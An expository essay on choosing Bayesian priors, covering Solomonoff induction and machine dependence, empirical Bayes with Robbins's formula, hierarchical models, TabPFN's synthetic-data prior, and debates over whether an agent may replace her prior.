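The sum includes only programs that need all their digits to produce x. Otherwise, it would count the same program again for every string of useless digits added to its end. A sequence has a high prior probability if a short program produces it, or if many programs do. Computer scientists call the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence its Kolmogorov complexity. A sequence of a million zeros has low complexity, while the results of a million coin tosses almost always have a complexity of about a million.

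To predict the next digit, you compare the probability of x with the probability of x followed by a 1:

P(next digit is 1 | x) = M(x1) / M(x)

Suppose you have seen ten zeros. On a real universal machine, infinitely many programs produce them, but we can show the arithmetic with an invented machine that has only three kinds of program.

| Program | Length in digits | Weight after ten zeros | Next digit |
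|---|---|---|---|
| Print zeros forever | 5 | 1/32 | 0 |
| Print ten zeros, then ones forever | 12 | 1/4,096 | 1 |
| Copy the rest of the input | 3, plus the ten zeros | 1/8,192 | 0 or 1, equally likely |

The probability that the next digit is 0 is 513/518, or about 99%. It is this high because the machine's program for endless zeros is short, not because anyone built in a rule that patterns continue.

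On a real universal machine, the probability of a change falls unevenly as a run gets longer. Rathmanner and Hutter note that a change is more probable after 1,000,000 identical digits than after 982,093, because a shorter program can specify 1,000,000. Both probabilities are tiny, and the probabilities for all run lengths have a finite sum.

### Why the weights can sum to less than one

Some programs stop producing output. Suppose the invented machine also has a 10-digit program that prints ten zeros and then runs forever without printing anything else. Its weight counts towards M(x) but not towards either continuation, so the next digit is now 0 with probability 0.961 and 1 with probability 0.009. These probabilities add up to 0.970, which is 0.030 short of 1.

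If there is sure to be a next digit, these probabilities are incoherent, and someone who bet by them could accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. One solution is to rescale the two probabilities so that they add to one. Another is to treat the missing 3% as the probability that the sequence has ended. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, asks why the digits shouldn't represent the possible ending too, if binary sequences can represent any prediction problem.

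No algorithm can identify all the programs that stall, although leaving them out would be simpler. Solomonoff considered averaging only over computable probability assignments that never stall, but the resulting mixture is not computable, so it is not one of the assignments it averages. Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, worked out the version that includes stalling programs, in which the mixture belongs to the class it averages over.

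Even this mixture is not fully computable. A computer can run all the programs in parallel and add each program's weight when that program prints x. The total rises towards M(x), but nobody can tell how far below M(x) it still is. A forecast for the next digit is a ratio of two such totals, so its estimate can move either towards or away from the right answer.

### The invariance theorem

All these numbers depend on the choice of universal machine, which is in effect a choice of programming language. The invariance theorem limits how much this choice matters. If U and V are universal machines, some program of length c makes U imitate V. Put that program in front of any program for V, and U will produce the same output. It follows that for every sequence x:

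K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

M_U(x) ≥ 2⁻ᶜ × M_V(x)

Here K is the Kolmogorov complexity, and c is the same for every x. As with the log(1/w) bound, the second inequality means that a forecaster using U loses at most c bits more than one using V, however many digits they predict. If c is 300, the extra loss over a million predictions averages at most 0.0003 bits per prediction. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers in the field usually treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine.

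For short sequences, 300 bits is a lot, because it allows two machines to give the same sequence probabilities that differ by a factor of 2³⁰⁰, a number with 91 digits. Markus Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010) gives a more extreme example. If s is the sequence produced by a million coin tosses, an ordinary machine gives s a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). The machine can be altered so that it prints s if its first input digit is 0, and otherwise passes the rest of the input to the ordinary machine. The altered machine is still universal, but it gives s a probability of more than 1/2.

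Sterkenburg points out that it matters whether you choose the machines or the sequence first. If you fix two machines and then look at longer and longer sequences, the complexities per digit that they assign converge. But if you fix a sequence first, you can find two machines that assign it complexities as far apart as you like.

### Zeros, then ones

On the invented machine, "zeros forever" took 5 digits and "ten zeros, then ones" took 12. A different machine with these lengths swapped would give the next digit after the same ten zeros a 99% chance of being 1.

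The second machine may seem perverse, but the length of a program depends on which instructions the language's designers made basic. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, notes that a Python program to print zeros forever takes two lines, while his program to print ten zeros and then ones takes six. Another language could have a single instruction for "ten zeros, then ones" and require several to print zeros forever.

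The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same problem in 1955 with the word "grue". An emerald is grue if it is green and someone has already observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has. Every emerald observed so far has been both green and grue, but the hypotheses "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" imply different colors for the next one. Which hypothesis is simpler depends on the language used to state them. Green seems simpler in English because the definition of grue mentions observation. But another language could have "grue" as a basic word, along with "bleen", for emeralds that are blue and observed or green and unobserved. Its speakers would find green more complicated, because they would have to define it as "grue if observed, bleen if not".

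If 0 stands for a green emerald and 1 for a blue one, the grue hypothesis becomes "zeros, then ones". Neth calls a machine "gruesome" if it has a short program for this hypothesis, and a universal prior based on such a machine gives the hypothesis a high weight. The universal prior therefore gives us a reason to expect another green emerald only if we can justify using an ordinary machine.

If the eleventh digit is 0, it rules out the program that the gruesome machine weighted most heavily, and the machine then gives another zero a probability of 0.9. Other machines have short programs that switch after a hundred zeros or a million. Rathmanner and Hutter accept that for any short sequence and any finite continuation, you can choose a machine that predicts that continuation. The bound on total loss limits how often a single machine can fail in this way. If its shortest program for endless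 zeros has 300 digits, it can give the next zero a probability of 1/2 or less at most 300 times, though those failures could come at any point in the sequence.

### The search for a natural machine

Müller tried to identify natural machines by comparing how easily machines imitate each other. His altered machine imitates the ordinary one as soon as it reads a 1. The ordinary machine needs about a million digits to imitate the altered one, because its program has to contain s. If contrived machines are generally hard to imitate, we could use this to give them low weights.

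He imagined a random walk among machines. After a universal machine reads its first digit, it treats the rest of its input as some other machine would. The first digit can be 0 or 1, and at least one of the two resulting machines is universal. The walk moves to the universal one, or picks one at random if both are universal, and then repeats. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each machine in the long run, those shares could serve as weights for averaging all the machines' priors.

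Müller proved that no such shares exist. He constructed a series of machines in which each turns into the next with a probability that quickly approaches one, so the walk can follow the series forever without returning. The walk does settle down within some smaller sets of machines, but someone has to choose the set.

A second proof helps to explain the failure. Renaming the outputs of every machine by the same computable rule doesn't change how the machines imitate each other, so the random walk would have to give a sequence and its new name the same probability. Some sets of these rules can turn any sequence into infinitely many others, and the probability they all share would have to be zero.

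One possible renaming flips every digit after the tenth. It turns "zeros forever" into "ten zeros, then ones", and an ordinary machine into a gruesome one. In Müller's own example, a physicist can describe the state of a box of gas by listing the particles' positions first or their velocities first. He concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. His proofs cover only his own method, but any other method would also need a reason to prefer some names to others.

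Averaging in a different way doesn't avoid the choice either. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) gives every universal machine some weight in a "hyperprior", a prior over priors, and proves that the resulting mixture is itself the universal prior of some machine. The hyperprior does let a predictor learn from a whole dataset which machines predict well. If the machine that generated the data has a weight of 2⁻³⁰⁰, the extra loss on 1,000 sequences is at most 300 bits, or 0.3 bits per sequence. But someone still has to choose the hyperprior. Young's partial answer to the question of natural machines is that any class of machines that is especially good for induction must rule out some ways of weighting hypotheses, but he does not identify such a class.

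### Neth's dilemma

Critics object that the universal prior depends on an arbitrary choice of machine and that nobody can compute it. Its defenders reply that the choice of machine stops mattering as data accumulate, and that people can use computable approximations. Neth argues that these two replies are incompatible.

The first answer works for the exact priors. Each universal prior gives positive probability to everything that any other does, by the invariance theorem, so the Blackwell–Dubins theorem implies that the priors' forecasts merge with probability one.

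The second answer replaces the exact prior with something a computer can calculate, perhaps by stopping each program after a fixed number of steps. But the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963, in a criticism of Carnap, that for every computable predictor there is a computable sequence on which it never does better than guessing. To build the sequence, we calculate the predictor's forecast at each step and choose a next digit to which it gives a probability of at most 1/2. Because the predictor is computable, the sequence is too.

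For Laplace's rule, the sequence is 010101…, if ties go to 0. After one 0, the rule gives another 0 a probability of 2/3, so the next digit is 1, the less likely digit. The counts are then tied, so the next digit is 0, and the pattern repeats. Over 1,000 digits, Laplace's rule loses about 1,005 bits. A universal prior loses at most the length of a short program for alternating digits, but it is not computable.

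Suppose a second forecaster uses Laplace's rule but reserves 1% of her prior for strict alternation. After 20 alternating digits, she is more than 99.99% sure of the next one, while Laplace's rule alone still gives it a probability of 1/2. She becomes more certain as the pattern continues, but the probability under Laplace's rule stays near 1/2 however long it lasts.

Laplace's rule is a very crude approximation to a universal prior, but Putnam's construction works against any computable predictor. Two approximations may fail on different sequences, so each may give positive probability to a sequence that the other rules out. In that case, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem no longer guarantees that they will merge. Neth adds a 2018 result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. If one prior gives positive probability to something that another rules out, the first must also give positive probability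 to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as they receive the same evidence.

The guarantee of convergence requires a prior that nobody can compute, so anyone who uses an approximation loses the guarantee. Finding the one natural machine for defining that prior would not fully solve this, because different methods of approximating the prior could still disagree forever.

Accepting only approximations that rule out the same sequences would restore convergence. But every computable prior rules out some computable sequences, so everyone would have to agree in advance to ignore certain patterns. Solomonoff's prior was attractive because it seemed to make such an agreement unnecessary.

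A defender might instead say that her real prior is the incomputable one and that she uses the approximations only to estimate it. Neth accepts that this would solve the problem if she could have such a prior. He doubts that a physical agent can, since it seems able to represent and act on only a computable one. Whether it can depends on what makes a prior an agent's own, which Neth leaves open.

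His argument does not show that the approximations predict badly, since each still has the log(1/w) guarantee for the hypotheses it includes. The argument also raises no new problem for subjective Bayesians, who never expected a prior free of substantive assumptions.

### Putting existing knowledge first

Rathmanner and Hutter answer the problem of the arbitrary machine differently. People rarely predict a short sequence knowing nothing else. If y is a record of what we already know and x is the new data, we should predict what follows the combined sequence yx. y could even contain all of science, which would make the sequence so long that the choice of machine would hardly affect the predictions.

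Past data can greatly reduce the bound on a predictor's total future error. For example, the data might be a complicated image, repeated over and over, that takes about a million digits to describe. Before the predictor has seen the image, the bound is about a million. After one copy, the bound is small, because a short program can repeat the image from the past data.

This is a good defence of a machine that someone chose before looking at the data. A machine that can fail only 300 times over billions of digits is unlikely to fail just after the end of y. But it doesn't solve Goodman's problem. None of our records of emeralds changes the odds between "always green" and "green until today, then blue", and someone could still choose a machine with a short program that reproduces y and then goes wrong. Rathmanner and Hutter say only that prior knowledge "largely" mitigates the problem. Solomonoff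 (2009) called the subjectivity that comes from needing personal experience a desirable feature of his theory.

One answer to the incomputability of universal priors is that an ideal can be useful even if nobody can reach it. No computer can search every possible game of chess, but in 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with an approximate search. The comparison is less helpful as a reply to Neth's dilemma, because chess programs all approximate perfect play of the same game, while there are infinitely many universal priors, and approximations to them can disagree permanently.

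### What the universal prior assumes

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that his prediction method, which favours simplicity, is reliable in the sense that its forecasts converge to the true probabilities if the data come from a computable process. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) argues that this does not prove that favouring simplicity works. The method's apparent preference for simplicity, it argues, is better understood as an assumption that the process producing the data is "effective", meaning roughly that a computer could carry it out.

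Sterkenburg's later paper explains why simplicity contributes so little to the reliability of universal priors. These priors are exactly the mixtures that give some computable positive weight to every hypothesis in Levin's class. One of them puts 90% of its weight on "ten zeros, then ones". The set of universal priors would also be the same if the random input came from a coin that landed on 1 two-thirds of the time, even though a program's weight would then depend on how many 1s it contained as well as on its length. Universal priors are all reliable because they include every hypothesis in the class, however they weight them.

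*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* tries to justify the preference for simplicity without assuming it. It assumes that some computation produces our world and, since we don't know which, treats the program as a random sequence of digits. Simple worlds are then more probable. But this applies the principle of indifference to programs, and it has the same difficulty as the cube factory, because which worlds count as simple depends on the language the programs are written in.

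The assumption that the world is computable is open to question. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked that nature is not, as far as he knew, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians". Rathmanner and Hutter's partial answer is that if any computable method predicts well, a universal prior will eventually do so too. For example, even if no program can calculate a coin's chance of heads, Laplace's rule is still a short program, and the universal prior's expected loss exceeds that of Laplace's rule by at most about the length of that program.

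Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, treat language models as approximations to Solomonoff's ideal predictor. Sterkenburg replies that this description fits too easily, because it fits any computable predictor, even one that gives every digit a probability of 1/2. For each one, someone can design a universal machine and limit its running time so that the predictor counts as an approximation to that machine's prior. He thinks it is more useful to find out which inductive bias a particular system has and what kinds of data that bias suits.

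## Estimating a prior from many similar problems

Solomonoff wanted a prior that would work for any subject, but an insurance company only needs one for its own drivers. It wants to predict how many claims each driver will make next year, and it has records for thousands of them. Each driver has an underlying rate of claims, and these rates have a real distribution across the company's customers. For a customer picked at random, that distribution is the true prior, just as Beta(50,50) is the true prior for a coin from a mint whose coins' biases follow that distribution. The company can't observe the underlying rates, but it can learn about their distribution from the claims.

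According to *Empirical Bayes for Large-scale Randomized Experiments* (2020), which concerns companies that test changes to their products, having the true prior in this sense has two practical benefits. Suppose a company analyses thousands of tests with the true prior. Of the changes to which it gives an 80% chance of being an improvement, about 80% will be improvements. And if it always makes the decision with the lowest expected loss, it will minimise its expected total loss over future tests. Both results assume that future tests come from the same distribution as past ones.

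### Robbins's formula

In 1956, the statistician Herbert Robbins showed that a company can sometimes get the predictions the true prior would give without working out the prior. He called the approach empirical Bayes. *Empirical Bayes*, a textbook chapter by Bradley Efron and Trevor Hastie, explains his formula using one year of claims from 9,461 drivers insured by a European company.

Suppose a driver with an underlying rate of θ claims a year makes x claims with the Poisson probability

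p(x | θ) = e^(−θ) θˣ / x!

Let g(θ) be the unknown prior, and let f(x) be the overall probability that a driver makes x claims, averaged over g. By Bayes' rule, the expected rate for a driver who made x claims is

E(θ | x) = ∫ θ p(x | θ) g(θ) dθ / f(x)

Multiplying the Poisson probability by θ turns θˣ into θˣ⁺¹, so θ p(x | θ) is the same as (x + 1) p(x + 1 | θ). The top line is therefore (x + 1) f(x + 1), which gives Robbins's formula:

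E(θ | x) = (x + 1) f(x + 1) / f(x)

The prior no longer appears, and the company can estimate f by counting drivers. Of its customers, 7,840 made no claims, 1,317 made one, and 239 made two. The forecast for a driver with no claims is therefore 1,317/7,840, or 0.168 claims next year. For a driver with one claim it is 2 × 239/1,317, or 0.363.

| Claims this year | Drivers | Forecast from Robbins's formula | Forecast with a fitted gamma prior |
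|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,840 | 0.168 | 0.164 |
| 1 | 1,317 | 0.363 | 0.398 |
| 2 | 239 | 0.527 | 0.633 |
| 3 | 42 | 1.33 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 14 | 1.43 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 4 | 6.00 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.75 | 1.57 |
| 7 | 1 | – | – |

The formula doesn't require an assumption about how much drivers differ. If they all had the same underlying rate, f would be a Poisson distribution and the formula would give everyone the same forecast, the overall average of 0.214. The forecasts rise with the number of claims because the counts show that some drivers are riskier than others. The formula still relies on the Poisson model, and using it to forecast next year's claims assumes that drivers' underlying rates stay the same.

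The formula is also unreliable where there are few drivers. Four people made five claims and four made six, so it predicts 6 claims for a driver who made five but only 1.75 for one who made six. Efron and Hastie get steadier forecasts by assuming that g belongs to the gamma family and choosing the member that best fits the counts. The forecast for a driver who made x claims is then roughly (0.70 + x)/(3.26 + 1), as if the company had already watched each driver for 3.26 years and seen 0.70 claims. This method again assumes a shape for the prior, but it still estimates the prior's average and spread from the data.

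How much that assumption matters depends on the question. In the 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet had spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice and 44 three times, and he asked how many new species another year would bring. If y₁, y₂ and so on are these counts, and t is the length of the new period divided by the old one, the expected number is about

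y₁t − y₂t² + y₃t³ − …

For one more year, t is 1/2 and the estimate is 45 new species, with a standard error of 11. Like Robbins's formula, this method requires no assumption about how common each species is, but it becomes unstable if the new period is longer than the old one. The statistician R. A. Fisher had used a gamma prior, which predicts 123 new species in four more years. Efron and Hastie call that prior "a mathematical convenience, not a fact of nature", and regard predictions far into the future as educated guesses. Two priors that fit Corbet's records equally well could imply different numbers of very rare species still to be found.

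### Hierarchical models

Many Bayesians are suspicious of Robbins's method because it uses a driver's claims both to estimate the prior and to update it. Kadane (2008), in *Comment on article by Gelman*, calls empirical Bayes a hybrid of Bayesian and classical methods. Efron (2019), in *Bayes, Oracle Bayes and Empirical Bayes*, likewise says it has both a frequentist and a Bayesian side. Replying to Kadane and other commentators, Gelman agrees that using the data to set the prior is cheating, but says that a hierarchical model can often serve the same purpose while conditioning on the data only once.

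A hierarchical model treats the prior's parameters as unknown. The insurance company could assume that drivers' rates come from a gamma distribution, put a prior on that distribution's average and spread, and condition on all 9,461 records together. It would then learn about each driver and the whole population at the same time. Its forecasts would allow for uncertainty about the population, which is small with thousands of drivers but would be large with ten. Empirical Bayes leaves out this uncertainty because it uses a single estimate of the prior.

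Gelman's example is a rare cancer in the 3,000 or so counties of the United States. If the true rates across counties follow a gamma distribution with parameters α and β, the estimate for a county with y cases among n people is

(α + y) / (β + n)

Suppose α is 20 and β is 400,000, which makes the average rate 5 per 100,000. A county with 1,000 people and one case has a raw rate of 100 per 100,000, but the estimate is only 5.2. A county with a million people and 70 cases has a raw rate of 7, and the estimate is 6.4. The same prior is strong for the small county and weak for the large one. Gelman uses this example to answer the complaint that a weak prior makes Bayesian methods pointless and a strong one makes new data pointless.

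Someone still has to choose the prior for α and β. Gelman says that statisticians usually need to worry only about this top level, because they can check the level below against thousands of counties but have only one set of counties to check the top level against. An analyst could add another level by studying many diseases and treating each disease's α and β as draws from a wider distribution, but that distribution would also need a prior. The choice at the top often matters less than a separate choice of prior for each county would, because data from every county help to correct it. With only three or four counties, it could matter a great deal.

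### Which problems count as similar

Gelman applies the same idea to priors in general. He defines the true prior as the distribution of the unknown quantity across all the problems to which statisticians will ever fit a particular model. We can't know it exactly, but any prior we use with the model approximates it. This sense of "true" depends on frequencies, unlike the senses that depend on rationality or on an agent's own standards. Gelman finds it helpful for judging methods that many people will use, but for a single analysis he would rather use what he knows about that problem.

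His co-author Hennig is more cautious. In *Probability Models in Statistical Data Analysis* (2020), he allows researchers to imagine a process that generates the unknown quantity, as long as they remember that the process is only a thought construct. He points out that a typical study involves only one value of the unknown quantity, which nobody observes directly. The data can therefore test the prior only very weakly, so researchers have to defend the prior in other ways and check how much their conclusions change under different priors. The insurance company can properly test any proposed distribution because it has data on 9,461 drivers.

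But even the company has to decide which drivers to include. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. The choice can change a forecast considerably, as in an example Jefferys gave in his exchange with Gelman under *what is a prior distribution*. A baseball player has 15 hits in his first 45 attempts, an average of 0.333. Jefferys recalled that major-league players' averages are usually around 0.24 or 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.035 to 0.040. A beta prior in the middle of those ranges predicts a future average of about 0.27. If the player is a pitcher, and pitchers average 0.150 with the same spread, the forecast falls to 0.21. Both priors match real frequencies, one among all players and the other among pitchers, and he belongs to both groups.

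The reason for using the narrower group is also a reason to narrow it further, since he is left-handed, 24 years old and in his first season. But each detail leaves fewer players to learn from, until he is the only one left and the prior adds nothing to his own record. Gelman answers a similar objection by putting the details into the model. Hierarchical models treat groups as exchangeable, meaning that the analyst has no information to tell them apart in advance. If the analyst does have such information, a regression can use it to predict each group's average, so that only the remaining errors have to be exchangeable. This usually works better than picking one group, but the analyst still decides which details to include and how they combine.

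Efron and Hastie say that in empirical Bayes, faith in the relevance of the other cases takes the place of a prior. One of their examples uses 844 cancer operations to estimate the chance that any one of a patient's lymph nodes is malignant. For a patient with three malignant nodes out of six, using the other patients' records lowers the estimate from 0.50 to 0.446. If she had an unusual type of cancer, her doctor might reasonably want to ignore those records.

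### Networks trained on invented datasets

Meta-learning means training a system on many tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. A network trained on the records of hundreds of insurers could learn how much drivers typically differ, much as the hierarchical model does. Prior-fitted networks such as TabPFN learn mostly from invented tasks instead, so the program that generates the tasks acts as the prior.

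Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, describe the generator of training data for the second version of TabPFN and call this generator "our prior". For each dataset, it first draws general properties such as the number of rows and columns. It then draws a random graph of causes and effects and feeds random numbers through it. Each link transforms the numbers with a small neural network, a decision tree or some other function, and adds noise. The generator picks some points in the graph as the table's columns and another as the quantity to predict. It may also distort or delete some values so that the network learns to handle messy tables. Because the general properties are random, this is a hierarchical prior, and the network has to infer from each table what kind of process probably produced it.

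The team trained the network on about 100 million of these datasets, which took two weeks on eight graphics cards. They then tested it on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. The task was to predict a category in 29 of them and a number in the other 28. The main method they compared it with was CatBoost, which combines many decision trees and must be retrained for each dataset. They scored the methods on each dataset from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best.

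| Task and settings | TabPFN | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Categories, default settings | 0.939 | 0.752 |
| Categories, tuned for each dataset | 0.952 | 0.822 |
| Numbers, default settings | 0.923 | 0.872 |
| Numbers, tuned for each dataset | 0.968 | 0.875 |

With default settings, TabPFN took an average of 2.8 seconds to predict categories and outperformed competing methods that had been tuned for four hours. Training only on invented tables had therefore given it a useful prior for real ones. But Hollmann and colleagues chose the generator's settings to cover what they expected real tables to look like, so the prior still drew on their knowledge of real data.

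### When real data differ from the generator

Suppose a designer trains a network on simulated coins with biases drawn from Beta(50,50), but the coins that people test have uniformly distributed biases. After 9 heads in 10 tosses, a perfectly trained network gives heads a probability of 0.54, while coins with that record land heads 83% of the time. Its expected log loss on the next toss is 0.28 bits higher than necessary. More tosses of each coin would reduce the error, but the network would start the next coin with the same wrong prior, however many coins it had seen. The insurance company can improve its prior as records accumulate, but the network's weights stay fixed until somebody retrains it. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that TabPFN's estimates of its own uncertainty are also closely tied to the designed prior.

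Further training on real data can help. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists Real-TabPFN, a version that continued its training on real tables. Hollmann and colleagues found that extra training on simple curves helped more when the curves resembled the ones in the test.

*Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) examines the kinds of real data on which such models fail. It compares three pretrained models, including TabPFN-2.6, with eight conventional methods on 142 datasets selected from 1,128 candidates. The pretrained models were clearly better on half of the datasets, and at least one of them equalled the best conventional method on another 20%. They clearly lost on the remaining 42 datasets. A statistical analysis, which also included the newer TabPFN-3, linked their poor results to datasets with more than 100,000 rows and to datasets that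 required predictions for a group missing from the examples, such as a new hospital or country.

The trouble with large tables seems to arise mainly because the networks are poor at using so many rows. A badly chosen prior is probably not the main cause, since a prior usually matters less when there are more data. A mismatch with the generator is a more plausible explanation for the trouble with new groups, because a network that has rarely seen such tasks in training will tend to assign them a low probability. But part of the gap on new groups came from how the benchmark prepared the tables, and TabPFN-2.6 did substantially better without that preparation.

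Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN, responded by changing the prior. *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026) describes a generator that produces more realistic tables with many columns, categories with many possible values, and test rows from groups missing from the training rows. The new model came first overall on a reduced version of Purucker and colleagues' benchmark. On tables with up to 100,000 rows, it matched the best conventional methods at predicting for new groups. When larger tables were included, carefully tuned conventional neural networks still predicted better for new groups and later periods.

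These results don't show how much the new prior contributed. TabPFN-3.5 also has 220 million parameters, about four times as many as its predecessor, and a new way of reading table cells. In some of the tests, Prior Labs let its models see which group each row belonged to, which the benchmark's usual procedure doesn't allow. But the designers used failures on real datasets to decide what the generator should produce next, which is like empirical Bayes with people's judgement in place of a formula.

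They also face the reference-class problem, because a model's ranking depends on which datasets go into the benchmark. In an example from Purucker and colleagues, Alice and Bob have the same table of card transactions. Alice wants to find fraud among past transactions, so a random sample of the table is a fair test of her model. Bob wants to stop fraud as it happens, so he has to test his model on transactions later than the ones it learned from. If fraudsters change their methods, a prior that works well for Alice could work badly for Bob.

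## Whether an agent may replace its prior

Prior Labs changed its prior after seeing which real datasets the old one handled badly. A company can do this with software, but many Bayesians think a person may not do it with her own beliefs. On their view, evidence turns her prior into a posterior, and nothing entitles her to replace the prior with another.

Suppose a forecaster with a Beta(50,50) prior sees 9 heads in 10 tosses, and her forecast for heads on the next toss rises from 0.50 to 0.54. She then decides that Beta(1,1) would have been a better prior and recalculates from that prior using the same ten tosses. Her forecast jumps to 0.83. Bayes' rule explains the rise to 0.54, given her original prior, but it doesn't explain the jump to 0.83. Someone who thinks of a prior as a fixed fact about an agent might say that she has found out what her prior was all along.

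### A prior for every possible result

Senn (2011), in *You May Believe You Are a Bayesian But You Are Probably Wrong*, sets a test for anyone who says that her prior expresses her beliefs. New data will change her probabilities, but she passes only if "no conceivable possible constellation of results" would make her wish she had started with a different prior. If any result would, her prior was wrong from the beginning, even if that result never occurs.

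Suppose the forecaster plans to use Beta(50,50) unless at least 9 of the first 10 tosses land the same way, in which case she will switch to Beta(1,1). Her plan, like any forecasting rule, determines a prior over sequences, but that prior isn't Beta(50,50). It is also rather odd, because it makes ten heads and a tail about 8.5 times as probable when the tail comes tenth as when it comes eleventh, although she has no reason to think that the order matters. A mixture that gives Beta(50,50) a weight of 90% and Beta(1,1) a weight of 10% would express her open-mindedness better. After 9 heads in 10 tosses, the mixture gives a forecast of 0.67 without her having to replace her prior.

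The statistician I. J. Good advised people to do this kind of thinking before the experiment. In his device of imaginary results, you imagine possible data and ask what you would believe if you saw them. *I need help*, a forum question about an exercise from Jaynes, describes how to work backwards from that belief to a prior. Suppose somebody claims to read minds and tries to guess numbers you pick from 1 to 10. You decide that after five correct guesses in a row, you would think the claim as likely to be true as false. Luck would produce those guesses one time in 100,000, while a real mind-reader would presumably always be right. Your prior odds on mind-reading must therefore be about 1 to 100,000.

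Good wanted people to choose a prior that they would still accept whatever the results. This is manageable for ten coin tosses, which have only eleven possible totals of heads. But one person's answers to 20 yes-or-no questions can form more than a million patterns, too many for anyone to consider individually. In a 1971 remark that Mayo quotes in *Can You change Your Bayesian prior?*, Good conceded that a person may change a prior in the light of actual results. He said this required "type II" rationality, his term for reasoning that allows for the time and effort that thinking takes.

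Lindley was more willing to allow this, writing in the same year that "if a prior leads to an unacceptable posterior then I modify it". This is consistent with his view that Bayesian theory was only about coherence, because coherence doesn't determine which of two conflicting judgements to give up. If a forecaster finds a Beta(50,50) prior reasonable but the resulting forecast of 0.54 absurd, she has to give up one of these opinions, and it could be the one about the prior.

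Statisticians usually ask a client for a prior and then calculate the posterior. Senn points out that it would be just as valid mathematically to show the client the data, ask for a posterior and calculate the prior it implies. For example, if a client sees 9 heads in 10 tosses and gives the next toss a 0.7 chance of heads, the only symmetric Beta prior that fits is Beta(5,5). Gelman agreed in *Philosophy of Bayesian statistics* (2012) that anyone who could really construct a prior she believed in could just as well look at the data and write down her posterior.

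But a prior that someone works out from her reaction to the data can't add any information to the data. Mayo objects that Lindley's practice seems to let people confirm whatever they like. The statistician David Cox saw "nothing intrinsically inconsistent in changing prior assessments" after seeing data, but warned that people can make even very surprising effects look plausible afterwards. If the mind-reader makes five correct guesses, an observer whose prior odds were 1 to 100,000 reaches even odds. If she then decides that a prior of 1 in 100 would have been more reasonable, she becomes 99.9% sure that mind-reading is real. A sceptic could protect his opinion just as easily by moving his prior to 1 in 10 billion.

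### Gelman's placeholders

In the comments under Mayo's post, Gelman described the whole model, including the likelihood as well as the prior, as a placeholder, the best an analyst has managed so far with limited time and computing power. The analyst fits the model and looks at its conclusions. If some of them don't make sense to her, she must know something that she left out of the model, so she improves it and fits it again.

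Many priors in applied work are placeholders of this kind. Senn discusses a 2005 paper that tried 13 priors for how much a treatment's effect varies between clinical trials. He argues that none could have represented the researchers' beliefs, because all 13 ignored the size of the effect, and large effects are much more likely to vary a lot.

Senn replied to Gelman that changing a prior is illegitimate, because a prior works like data the analyst already has, and no statistical procedure allows her to change her data. He was willing to call replacing a bad placeholder prior "sensible cheating", and thought the analyst might find some way to allow for it in her conclusions. He also saw a problem with keeping a placeholder because the data look fine. The calculation then assumes she would have kept it whatever the data showed, so her conclusions are too strong.

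The coin example gives an idea of how overconfident a forecaster can be if she ignores her own readiness to change priors. Suppose a mixture of 90% Beta(50,50) and 10% Beta(1,1) accurately describes how ready she was to replace the first with the second. The first ten tosses produce 5 heads, so she sees no reason to switch. Using Beta(50,50) alone, she gets a probability of about 1 in 80,000 that the coin's chance of heads is below 0.3 or above 0.7. Using the mixture, she would get about 1 in 155. Her forecast for the next toss is 1/2 either way, so the mistake would matter only to someone worried about badly biased coins.

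Gelman's procedure doesn't pass Senn's test, but it may not need to. The test is for priors that express beliefs, and an analyst who replaces a placeholder is correcting a poor description of what she knows. However, she then can't read the resulting posterior as exactly how confident she ought to be. Keith O'Rourke, who joined the discussion, agreed with Senn about the mathematics but preferred Gelman's approach, and said that nobody should take posterior probabilities at face value anyway.

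### Bets, plans and expected accuracy

Philosophers mostly discuss whether a person may change her ur-prior, or standards of evidence, when she has no new evidence. Ye lists several arguments that she may not. The simplest is that someone who has learned nothing new can condition only on what she already knew for certain, which leaves every probability unchanged. But this argument relies on the rule of conditioning, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that the rule covers every rational change of mind.

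A more ambitious argument is that breaking the rule costs money. Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* gives an example, adapted here to bets on the weather. In the evening, a woman thinks there is a 50% chance of clouds at dawn and, if there are clouds, a 75% chance of rain. Overnight she will replace her prior, so if she sees clouds, she will put the chance of rain at only 65%. A bookmaker who knows this offers her two bets in the evening and, if there are clouds, another at dawn.

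| Weather | Evening bet on clouds and rain | Evening bet on clouds | Dawn bet against rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clouds, then rain | +$25 | +$5 | −$35 | −$5 |
| Clouds, no rain | −$75 | +$5 | +$65 | −$5 |
| No clouds | $0 | −$5 | no bet | −$5 |

Each bet looks exactly fair to her when the bookmaker offers it, so an extra cent is enough to make her accept. She loses $5, less the extra cent or two, whatever the weather. If she had kept her prior, the dawn bet would have looked bad and she would have turned it down.

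The bookmaker has to make his evening offers before she changes her mind, so he needs to know what change may be coming. These bets are a reason against planning to replace a prior, but nobody could use them to exploit an unforeseen change. Hedden, who rejects the whole argument, compares the woman in the evening and the woman at dawn to two people in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does what seems best to her, and together they do badly. When two people lose money in this way, we don't conclude that either is irrational. Hedden sees no reason to judge one person at two different times more harshly, but this is the point his opponents dispute.

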